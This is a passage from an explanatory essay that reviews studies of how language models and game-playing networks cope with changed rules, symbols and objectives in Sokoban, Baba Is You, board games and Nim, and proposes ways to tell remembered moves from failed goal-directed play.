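Each score comes from 256 levels, so chance can shift a score near 20% by about 5 points either way. None of the score differences between the original and new symbols is clearly larger than chance could produce, so any knowledge of Sokoban the model had didn't depend on the usual symbols.

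But the small model had not learned much. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 27.7% of the original levels without any special training. Some of the small model's successes also look like luck. In the level above, it wrote that it had already reached the target and now had to "push the target". Its first two moves ran into a wall, and the third happened to push the box the right way. It solved the level on its eighth move. A random-move baseline would show how many levels a player can solve by luck.

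The drop on the bigger levels is hard to interpret because the grid and the number of boxes changed together. The tests also ended after ten moves. If this limit applied to the bigger levels too, many of them may have been impossible to finish, however well the model planned.

### New words for the same moves

Imitation worked far better than reinforcement learning (RL) in the same study. A model that Wang and colleagues trained to copy a search program's moves solved 74.6% of the original levels. Many researchers suspect that this kind of training, called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), teaches models to memorize. The title of a 2025 paper by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues, "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes", sums up this view.

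Lin, Sang and colleagues examined this claim in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (October 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 3,981 positions from six-by-six levels with one box, each paired with the next move chosen by a search program. In every training prompt, the allowed answers were "up", "down", "left" and "right". Some test prompts replaced these commands with letters, numbers or arbitrary symbols, and explained what each one meant. This makes a disguised game, since every level has the same solution as before. Other tests kept the commands but used a ten-by-ten grid, a second box, or both.

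The table shows the percentage of levels that Qwen solved within 30 moves:

| Training | Original | Letters | Numbers | Arbitrary symbols | Bigger grid | Two boxes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Moves, varied commands | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 53 | 33 | 9 |
| Worked reasoning | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 53 | 57 | 28 |
| Worked reasoning, varied commands | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 74 | 58 | 40 |
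| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 34 | 36 | 10 |

The score fell from 98% to 0% because the models kept answering in the old words, which the renamed game rejected, not because they could no longer choose good directions. Lin and colleagues tested this with a "fake" environment, in which the prompt asked for numbers but the game accepted only the original words. Qwen solved 93% of these levels and Llama 90%.

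Early in training, the models mostly answered with the new commands when the prompt asked for them. They lost this ability as training went on. The list of commands never changed in the training data, so a model could ignore it without performing worse in training.

To fix this, Lin and colleagues picked four random words as the commands for each training example and stated their meanings in the prompt. Qwen then solved 84–92% of the levels with unfamiliar commands and solved none in the fake environment. Llama improved similarly, from 0% to 85–91%.

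### What the models had memorized

The first failure can be called memorization only in the sense that the models had learned fixed names for the four directions. It doesn't show that they had memorized solutions, and the 64% on the bigger grid is evidence against that, because none of those boards appeared in the new training. A model could still have relied on smaller patterns, such as what to do when the worker stands next to the box.

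Training on varied commands didn't help with the harder levels, and it lowered Qwen's score on the bigger grid from 64% to 53%. Training on worked reasoning raised Qwen's score with two boxes from 35% to 57%, but its score stayed at 22% when the commands were arbitrary symbols. This suggests that the failures had more than one cause, because if memorization alone had caused them, each kind of training should have helped with both new commands and harder levels.

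It is less clear why worked reasoning helped. The examples came from Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained on Sokoban with reinforcement learning, so the smaller gap may partly reflect a better teacher model. Lin and colleagues also chose the checkpoint of each model with the highest average score on these same tests, which probably makes all the scores a little too high.

In the same study, researchers changed an actual rule in a card game where the player combines four cards into an expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings always counted as 10 in training but as 5 in one test. After training on answers only, Llama's score fell from 71% to 0%. It got 68% when the researchers scored its answers by the old values, so it had evidently kept using 10. Qwen's score fell from 61% to 23%, but it got only 1% by the old values, so it had mostly stopped using 10. Its drop needs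 another explanation, such as weaker arithmetic with unfamiliar combinations.

### Long corridors under ordinary rules

A bigger level usually takes more moves, and this alone can defeat a model. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with one box:

```
###########
#P___X___O#
###########
```

The solution to this Sokoban puzzle is to move right seven times. The box can't get stuck, and there is no wrong route to choose. The corridors were between 5 and 100 squares long, and the models had to give all their moves at once, without seeing the board change. GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2025, became unreliable when a solution took more than about 25 to 30 moves.

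Monti and colleagues mainly blame counting. If a model miscounts with probability *p* at each square, then it gets a corridor of *n* squares right with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 2%, the formula gives 60% for 25 squares, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100. It doesn't fit GPT-5-mini's unexpectedly good results at a length of about 50. Monti and colleagues suspect memorization but had no way to check.

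The scoring made counting matter even more than it does in Sokoban, because an answer was correct only if it matched the shortest solution exactly. In the corridor above, an eighth "right" would count as wrong, even though the box would stay on the target because there is a wall behind it. Only an answer with too few moves would leave the level unsolved.

A second experiment supports the counting explanation. GPT-5-mini described each corridor in a formal planning language, and a separate solver then found the solution. Only seven of 320 attempts contained syntax errors, but accuracy still fell as the corridors got longer, because the model often described a corridor of the wrong length. The solver can't make planning mistakes, so these errors came from reading the map.

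Lin and colleagues' models had an easier task in this respect, since they saw the new position after every move. Tests of larger boards should therefore state whether the model sees each new position, and should compare levels whose solutions are similar in length.

### Changing what a push does

Most published changes to Sokoban affect its symbols, commands or size. They don't alter what a push does or what counts as a solution, so they can't show whether a model adapts to new physics or a new objective.

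A version in which the worker pulls boxes instead of pushing them would be a good test, because it is ordinary Sokoban played backwards. Researchers could take a solved level, make the boxes' original squares the new targets, and ask the model to pull the boxes back. Reversing the old solution solves the new level in the same number of moves, provided that the worker can choose whether to pull. A worker who can pull can also get a box out of a corner, where it would be stuck forever in ordinary Sokoban. If a model treated a level as lost because a box was in a corner, it would probably be applying the old rule.

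### Rules made of movable blocks

In *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game from 2019, the player can change the rules during play. The player pushes blocks around a grid, as in Sokoban, but some blocks carry words, and words in a line form a rule. WALL IS STOP prevents anyone from walking through walls until the player pushes the word STOP out of line. FLAG IS WIN makes touching a flag the objective, and WALL IS YOU puts the player in control of the walls.

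A player therefore has to work out what a rule change would achieve and how to push the blocks into place. In June 2025, van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn (*Baba is LLM*, 2025) tested six models on 14 fairly easy levels and graded their written answers in four steps, from reading the level to listing the moves. GPT-4o did best. It often described the problem and the solution correctly, but it also often listed moves that didn't carry out its plan. It sometimes proposed breaking rules that the player couldn't break in that level.

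When the rule FLAG IS WIN was active, most models made the plausible assumption that the level contained a flag, but in two levels the player first had to create one. Van Wetten and colleagues also trained two small models, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, on questions about the game and on 15 levels with solutions. Both became better at analysing levels but not clearly better at solving them. The models had only 15 solved levels to learn from, so the result is weak evidence about what more training could achieve.

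*Orak* (2025), which tests models on a range of video games, found a similar gap between planning and execution. In *Baba Is You*, models that don't reason at length typically broke WALL IS STOP and got no further. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two reasoning models set up a way to win. Models sometimes proposed a sensible plan, such as forming FLAG IS WIN at a particular place, but overlooked how a push would move the blocks. Such a failure is poor evidence that the model was relying on recall, because it had found the right rule to build.

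Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, looked more directly at whether familiar meanings get in the way. They used 45 situations, many with rules that contradict common sense, such as WALL IS YOU, and measured how likely a model was to continue with the word that fits the rule or the word that fits the usual meaning:

difference = P(word that fits the rule) − P(word that fits the usual meaning)

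Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model, had a difference of −0.18, so it favoured the usual meaning. It did so more strongly than the 8-billion-parameter version, even though larger models usually reason better. When the researchers wrote the same rules as computer code, the larger model's difference rose to +0.29.

Xu and colleagues conclude that everyday language triggers associations that code does not. This is plausible, but code may also state the rule more clearly, and the test measured the probability of a word rather than success in the game. The models also did not reason at length before answering. A model that avoids harmless lava is relying on what it learned about the word in training, not on moves remembered from an earlier version of the game.

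Xu and colleagues' remedy resembles the varied commands in Sokoban. They trained models on pairs of identical maps with opposite rules, such as WALL IS STOP and WALL IS PASS, so that a model could never get the right answer from the map alone. The model had to write a program that captured the current rules, and a separate search program then used it to find moves. They report that this approach beat methods that write and debug such a program during the test. Because the search program handles the goal-directed play, good results mainly show that the model read the rules correctly.

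### Training on 45 rule variants

If varied commands teach a model to read the list of commands, varied rules might teach it to read the rules. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tried this in September 2026 with nine variants of each of five board games. Every variant kept the board and the set of possible moves the same size:

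| Game | Changes to the moves | Changes to winning or scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Connect 4 | Restricted openings, locked columns | Exactly four in a row, four with a gap, only some directions count |
| Tic-Tac-Chess (three in a row with chess queens) | When players place pieces, how pieces move, jump or capture, locked squares | Direction of the winning line |
| Domineering (players place dominoes until one can't) | Which way each player's dominoes lie, contact and opening rules | Whether a blocked player wins, loses or draws |
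| First Attack (no two stones may share a line) | Which nearby squares are forbidden, locked openings | Whether the last move wins or loses |
| 3 6 9 (players score by filling lines) | Locked centre or corners | Line lengths and points, straight or diagonal lines |

The training data came from search programs that had learned the games through self-play. The language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote its own answer to each position. Training then adjusted the model, word by word, towards what a copy of it would write if it could see the search program's analysis.

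The researchers tested the model on 15 other games. The game score is an average that counts a win as 100 and a draw as 50:

| Qwen3-4B-Base | Game score | Legal moves (%) | Mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.0 | 65.0 | 24.1 |
| After training on the base games | 39.9 | 75.1 | 36.6 |
| After training on the variants | 42.4 | 77.3 | 39.2 |

Training on games evidently helped with the new ones, although some of the improvement came from making fewer illegal moves, which count as failures. Much of the improvement also didn't depend on having search programs supply the training moves. The game score still reached 35.1 when a simple rule-based program supplied them instead.

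The additional benefit of the variants is much less certain. Models trained on them did better at every checkpoint, but the checkpoints come from the same two training runs, so they are not independent evidence. The figures for the base games also exactly match those from the main experiment, which used a different set of four games. If the researchers reused those results, the two runs differed in their games as well as in the variety of rules.

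The game scores also have problems. In the main experiment, the trained model won 45% of its games but had an average score of 39.9, which is impossible if every win counts as 100 and both figures cover the same games. Most win rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be if each model had played only about 20 games. In that case, a difference of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance.

Some of the new games are also familiar, including ordinary tic-tac-toe and several others in which three in a row wins, as in Tic-Tac-Chess. Molfetta and colleagues could test more directly whether varied training makes play less dependent on familiar rules by training one model on ordinary Connect 4 and another on eight of its variants, and then testing both on the ninth.

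### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In all these experiments, researchers have to infer how a model chose its answers from the answers themselves. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) instead looked for plans inside a network. They studied a smaller network, not a language model, that learned only Sokoban, by reinforcement learning for 250 million moves on eight-by-eight levels with four boxes. It had no built-in planning procedure or model of the game.

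The researchers trained probes on the network's internal activity to predict, for each square, the direction from which the worker would next step onto it and the direction in which the worker would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network appeared to extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a short route turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one. Its plans also became more accurate if the researchers made the worker stand still for five moves before starting.

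A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built 200 levels where the worker could take a short or a long path, and changed the network's activity to represent the long one. Depending on which of the network's three layers they edited, the worker then solved the level by the long path 90–99% of the time, compared with 28–34% after random edits of the same size. In another 200 levels, they tried to make the worker push a box along a longer route, which worked 56–81% of the time, compared with 4–32% for random edits.

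The plans therefore influence the moves, which is strong evidence that the network chooses at least some moves for their consequences. The probes also revealed plans in levels unlike those the network had trained on, including some with extra boxes and targets and some in which walls appeared or disappeared during play. But for these levels we have only examples, without success rates, so we don't know how often the plans worked.

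It's also uncertain whether similar plans would be as easy to find in a language model. This network's internal activity forms a grid that matches the board, so the researchers knew where to look for information about each square. The network's ability to plan also doesn't mean that it could adopt a new goal, because, like the chess network that played Horde, it receives only the board.

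## How to tell a remembered move from a failed attempt at the new goal

Researchers usually have only a language model's moves and its written reasoning to go on, and can rarely look for plans inside the model as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban network. The size of a drop in performance under changed rules doesn't identify the cause, because a model that repeats remembered moves can lose just as often as one that follows the new rules but calculates badly. However, the two models should make different mistakes.

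### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What the errors look like | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Default-game errors | Mostly in conflict positions, including easy ones |
| Weak goal-directed play | Moves that look good one or two moves ahead under the new rules | Wherever the danger lies further ahead, with or without a conflict |
| Misunderstood rule | Moves that would be good under the mistaken rule | Wherever the rule matters, along with failed comprehension checks |
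| Misread board | Illegal moves, or good moves for a different position | In the default game as well as the variant |

Recall and weak goal-directed play are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases the player can understand the new rule, read the board correctly, and make a legal move.

Researchers have already compared errors in this way for models that take images as well as text. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) edited pictures of familiar things to give them an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears, and asked 16 models to count the parts. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, where people scored 97.5%. On the edited pictures, 39.1% of the answers gave the usual number and 11.4% gave another wrong number, so the usual number accounted for 77% of the errors. The researchers argue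 that models that simply counted badly would have spread their errors over different numbers.

The argument is good, but 77% means little without a baseline. The models chose from four answers, so if the usual number was always among them, random guessing would produce it in a third of the errors. Miscounting by one often gives the usual number too, for example when a four-legged animal has lost a leg. But when the models had to supply their own number, the usual one still accounted for about 74% of the errors. The models also gave the usual number 64–67% of the time when the edit had removed parts, compared with 22–36% when it had added some. Ordinary miscounts wouldn't obviously produce this difference.

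*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) included altered game boards, such as a chess starting position with one piece missing and boards with an extra row. The five leading 2025 models it tested had answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered images, 75.7% of answers were the familiar ones, a figure the researchers call the *bias rate*. This rate rises both when a model makes more errors and when more of its errors are familiar answers. Dividing it by the error rate gives the share of errors that were familiar answers. Average accuracy was about 17%, so that share was roughly nine in ten.

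Alzahrani and colleagues mostly used small numbers so that counting ability would matter less. The equivalent in a game is a conflict position where the new rule makes the old best move lose immediately. A player who makes that move can't have lost by failing to look several moves ahead.

### Counting default-game errors

Suppose that a model chooses one move in each of 200 conflict positions. Each position has 30 legal moves, of which 15 are bad, including the best move of the default game. The model makes 80 errors, and 50 of them are default-game errors. All the numbers in this example are invented:

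| | Errors | Default-game errors | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80 | 50 | 63% |
| Random player | 100 | 7 | 7% |
| One-move-ahead player | 90 | 40 | 44% |

The random player chooses the old best move once in 30 positions, or about seven times in 200. If the model's 80 errors had been spread evenly across the 15 bad moves, about five would have been default-game errors. The model made 50 default-game errors, so chance can't explain them.

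The old best move is often a capture or a check, which almost any player trying to win would find attractive. We therefore need to compare how often the model chooses it with how often a weak player of the variant would, without any memory of the default game, rather than with how often it would be chosen by chance.

The one-move-ahead player is a program that estimates this. It applies the new rules to each of its legal moves and picks the one that gives it the best material balance, without considering the opponent's reply. In atomic chess, it might capture a queen, blow up a rook as well, and overlook that the explosion has opened a line to its own king. Capturing the queen may also be the best move in standard chess, but the program chose it for its consequences under atomic rules.

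This is the fairer baseline because it represents the competing explanation, that the model tried to pursue the new goal and failed. In the example, the program makes 40 default-game errors, so the model's 50 no longer look remarkable. If the model's 80 errors had the same mix as the program's, about 36 would be default-game errors. The model made about 14 more than that, a much smaller excess than the one over chance.

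Comparing the moves position by position is better still. Suppose that 35 of the model's 50 default-game errors come from the 40 positions where the program also made the default-game move. Both explanations predict those errors. The other 15 come from the 160 positions where the program made a different move, and a random player would make about five default-game errors there. The case for recall therefore depends mainly on these 15 errors.

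The opening 1. e4 d5 in atomic chess belongs to this more informative group. The capture 2. exd5 removes one pawn from each side, so the player that looks one move ahead has no reason to prefer it to the other 30 legal moves. If a model keeps choosing it, the preference probably comes from standard chess.

The result depends on how far ahead the program looks. A model that looks two moves ahead will avoid some traps that catch the program and fall into others. Researchers could run the program at several depths and use the depth where it makes about as many errors as the model. They should also try different piece values, because the usual ones come from standard chess and may be wrong for the variant.

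An experiment by Arghal and colleagues shows why the baseline matters. In some of their mazes, GPT-OSS-20B had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to its goal. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associated keys with progress in games. This is plausible, but in an open area, two of the four directions usually bring a player closer to any given object, so even random moves might go towards the key about half the time. Non-optimal moves were also rare, making up only 2.8% of the model's moves.

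### Separating misread boards from misunderstood rules

Illegal moves can help researchers identify a misread board, but they have to sort the moves by type first. Balogh and Jelasity distinguish seven kinds of error in their chess networks. Two of them, moving a piece that doesn't exist and moving one that belongs to the opponent, suggest that the network is tracking the board incorrectly. Others concern the rules, such as choosing a piece that can't move or making an illegal move with one that can. These two rule errors were among the most common for every network.

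Even this division isn't clear, because a network that tracks a pawn's position incorrectly may output a bishop move that passes through the pawn, which looks like an error about how bishops move. Asking a general-purpose model which pieces stand on the bishop's diagonal could settle such a case.

A misread board can also lead to legal but bad moves. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's apparent map of each maze from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were among the best moves on the reconstructed map. In many of these cases, the model may therefore have been heading for the goal in a maze it had misread. However, the probes identified only about 70–75% of the cells correctly, and even a randomly wrong map would make some bad moves look good. Repeating the calculation with maps from other mazes would give a baseline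 for this effect.

Comprehension checks can test for a misunderstood rule, but a question just before the move may act as a reminder and improve the model's play. Asking in a separate conversation avoids this, but the model may answer correctly there and still fail to apply the rule during the game. Researchers could use both and see whether the reminder reduces default-game errors. When Co and Konuganti found a model playing a move it had just refuted, the refutation itself served as a comprehension check.

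### New rules with an old objective

A variant can change how the game works, what counts as winning, or both. A player may follow the new rules but still play for the old goal, or play for the new goal but still calculate by the old rules. A simple game can show which of these mistakes the player made.

In the default game, two players take turns removing one, two or three objects from a pile of 14, and whoever takes the last object wins. In the variant, players can remove up to four, and whoever takes the last object loses. Each combination of rules and objective has a different winning move:

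| | Old objective: the last object wins | New objective: the last object loses |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule: take up to 3 | Take 2, leaving 12 | Take 1, leaving 13 |
| New rule: take up to 4 | Take 4, leaving 10 | Take 3, leaving 11 |

If players can take up to three objects per turn, a player who leaves a multiple of 4 can always bring the opponent's turn and their own next turn to a total of four, and so takes the last object. If taking the last object loses, it is better to leave one more than a multiple of 4, so that the opponent eventually faces a single object. If players can take up to four, the same reasoning works with multiples of 5.

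In the variant, the only winning move is to take three. A player who takes four has probably understood the new rule but kept the old objective, and one who takes one has probably understood the new objective but kept the old rule. Taking two suggests that the player has ignored both changes. A random player would choose each of these moves a quarter of the time, so a single answer isn't enough to establish which explanation is right. Researchers can also test piles of 34 and 54, which separate the four combinations of rule and objective in the same way.

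Published experiments cover only parts of this table. Lin and colleagues changed the value of the face cards in their card game but left the target at 24, so they could test only whether a model kept using the old values. Wu and colleagues swapped the knights and bishops, which changed neither how the pieces move nor the objective. Chess960 and disguised games also leave both unchanged.

*Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) changed only the objective of each game. It showed fourteen models finished boards from tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes, and asked them to name the winner or the loser. Under the reversed rules, a player who completed a line lost in the first two games, and the player with fewer pieces or boxes won in the other two. Average accuracy on the same boards fell from 67.1% to 52.5% when the rules were reversed.

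There were no draws, so guessing between the two possible answers would be right half the time. A score near 50% could mean a model was confused or used each rule some of the time. But Molmo2-4B, a small open model, was right only 22.2% of the time in reversed Reversi, so it probably judged most of those games by the old objective. Across the four games, the strongest model, GPT-5.2, scored 88.0% with the original rules and 76.4% with the reversed rules. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with the reversed rules, at 71.7% compared with 66.8%.

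Alam also changed the wording to find out where the trouble lay:

| Prompt | Usual rules (%) | Reversed rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the winner or loser | 67.1 | 52.5 |
| Asks directly who has more or fewer pieces, or who has completed a line | 71.0 | 68.8 |
| Replaces "winner" and "loser" with the made-up words KAP and POM | 65.4 | 63.1 |
| Also explains that KAP is a favourable outcome and POM an unfavourable one | 66.2 | 53.5 |

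The models could identify the player with fewer pieces almost as well as the one with more, but they had trouble treating fewer pieces as a success. A comprehension check that asked only about the pieces would therefore have missed the problem. The gap didn't depend on images, since it also appeared when the models received the boards as text, with scores of 69.2% and 58.6%. Step-by-step reasoning raised both scores, to 85.0% and 74.1%, but left a gap of about 11 points.

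This is the cleanest evidence that models can keep applying an old objective when it is the only thing that has changed. But the models were judging finished games. A model that names the right winner has understood the new objective, but we don't know whether it could play towards it.

In the Horde games of Mészáros and colleagues, the network did choose moves, but it was never given the new objective when it played Black. Standard Stockfish has a similar problem. The researchers note that it can't play Horde because it searches for checkmate and White has no king. A player can therefore fail at a variant even when its play is entirely goal-directed, because it is pursuing the wrong objective.

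Atomic chess changes both how captures work and how a player can win, so a model may account for both changes, only one, or neither. Co and Konuganti conclude that the models often fail to apply both changes when choosing a move. Mean Win% loss can't separate the two failures, but selected positions could. A capture next to the model's own queen, far from both kings, tests only whether the model accounts for the explosion. A model that is in check and can blow up the enemy king should do so, because that wins at once. If a model handles explosions well in the first kind of position but escapes check in the second, it may still be pursuing the old goal.

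### Measures that allow for limited ability

Comparing errors shows whether a remembered move or a failed attempt at the new goal is the better explanation. Two groups have instead tried to measure how goal-directed a player is, without assuming that every weak player lacks a goal.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well an objective predicts a player's choices. For a single decision, they assume that

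P(move) is proportional to e^(*β* × value of the move)

where the value depends on the objective and *β* represents skill. At *β* = 0, the player moves at random, and as *β* grows, the player chooses the best move more reliably. They find the *β* that fits the player best and compute

score = average of [log P(move) − log(1 / number of moves)]

for the moves that the player actually makes. The score is 0 if the objective predicts the moves no better than chance.

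In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the score is 0.19, and if it always does, the score is 0.69. A mouse that sometimes goes the wrong way can therefore still count as partly goal-directed. The maximum score rises with the number of options, to 3.4 for 30 legal moves, so raw scores from different games aren't directly comparable.

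This measure can mislead when applied to reversed games. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because a negative *β* predicts its behaviour equally well. Similarly, a model that keeps completing rows in reversed tic-tac-toe could score highly for the new objective by reliably doing the opposite of what it requires. MacDermott and colleagues mention the simple fix of making the score negative when a player does worse than random. Researchers could also calculate the score for the old objective and see which objective predicts the moves better.

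Another problem is that *β* represents weak play as random. A player who looks only one move ahead isn't random, and may fall into the same trap every time. Scored by the true values of its moves, such a player could appear to be trying to lose. Using the values that a one-move-ahead player would calculate should give a fairer score. The model of human play by Collins and colleagues worked in much this way, and it predicted people's moves better than a model of expert play.

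*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* starts from what a model can do and asks how much of it the model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score its skills permit − random score)

A result of 1 means the model uses its skills fully, and 0 means it does no better than random. A result above 1 means the researchers have underestimated its skills.

In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that contained random errors. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate one block's height as a task on its own. They then simulated a builder that made errors of this size but always used the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. In March and April 2025, all the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should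 probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. This resembles the behavior of the chess models that played moves they had just refuted.

The method carries over to a game variant. The invented example with 200 conflict positions can serve again:

1. Record how often the model chooses a good move. With 80 errors, it does so in 60% of the positions.
2. Calculate the same figure for a random player. Half of the moves are good, so this is 50%.
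3. Test the skill separately. Show the model one move at a time and ask whether it is good or bad under the new rules. Suppose that it is right 90% of the time for both kinds.
4. Simulate a player that judges all 30 moves with this accuracy and picks at random from those it considers good. On average, it accepts 13.5 of the 15 good moves and 1.5 of the 15 bad ones, so it makes a good move about 90% of the time.
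5. Put the three figures into the formula: (60 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.25.

The model improves on random play by only a quarter as much as its judgement of single moves would allow, so its errors can't all come from failing to recognize bad moves.

The result depends on how the researchers test the skill. Judging 30 moves takes far more work than judging one, so the model needs enough room to reason in the full task. It also has to infer that it should compare the moves. If it also makes little effort on the separate questions, the researchers will underestimate its skill and overestimate its goal-directedness.

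Recall can also distort the model's judgements. A model may judge most moves correctly but overrate the best move of the default game. The separate questions should therefore include that move in every position and ask for a rating instead of "good" or "bad". If the model rates that move highly and plays it, the formula will count the choice as goal-directed because it matches the model's judgement, even though the judgement came from memory. If the model rates the move as a blunder and plays it anyway, the formula will lower its score. Neither result identifies recall by itself, because a model that checks too few moves also gets a low score, so the count of default-game errors is still necessary.

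*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* criticizes MacDermott and colleagues' definition of goal-directedness and argues that nobody can measure it objectively. With a rule variant, researchers can at least ask a narrower question, whether the old or the new objective better predicts the moves. The answer still depends on how they model a weak player, but they can state which model they used and test others.

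### Does success on a variant prove goal-directed play?

Good play in conflict positions is better evidence of goal-directed play than good play in the default game. A player who relied only on standard chess would blunder in all of Co and Konuganti's atomic chess positions.

But a player may remember a published variant such as atomic chess, or recognize a disguised game, as the models in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* often did. Success can also come from a habit that happens to suit the variant. For example, the chess network won Horde games by capturing undefended pieces.

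In Alam's training experiments, models trained on one version of the winning rule got better at that version and worse at the opposite one. A model trained on the reversed rules would have seemed to follow instructions well if it had been tested only on reversed games. Its results on ordinary games showed that it had partly replaced one fixed response with another. Training on both versions improved performance on both, presumably because the models then had to use the rule in the prompt.

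A stronger test therefore gives a model the same position under several sets of rules. With 14 objects in the pile, the winning move is to take two, one, four or three, depending on the rules. A model that switched correctly each time, for this pile and others, couldn't be relying on one remembered move per position. It might have memorized the method of leaving multiples of 4 or 5, but it would still have to apply that method to the stated rules, as with the binary method for Nim.

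Combining rule changes makes the answers harder to remember. Ten optional rules that players can switch on or off independently give 1,024 different games, and very few have probably been played often enough to leave a useful record. Researchers could compare how well a model plays popular combinations and rarely played ones that are no harder. If it did well only on the popular ones, its success would probably come from recall. If it did equally well on both, and changed its moves when the rules required it, recall of particular games would be a poor explanation.
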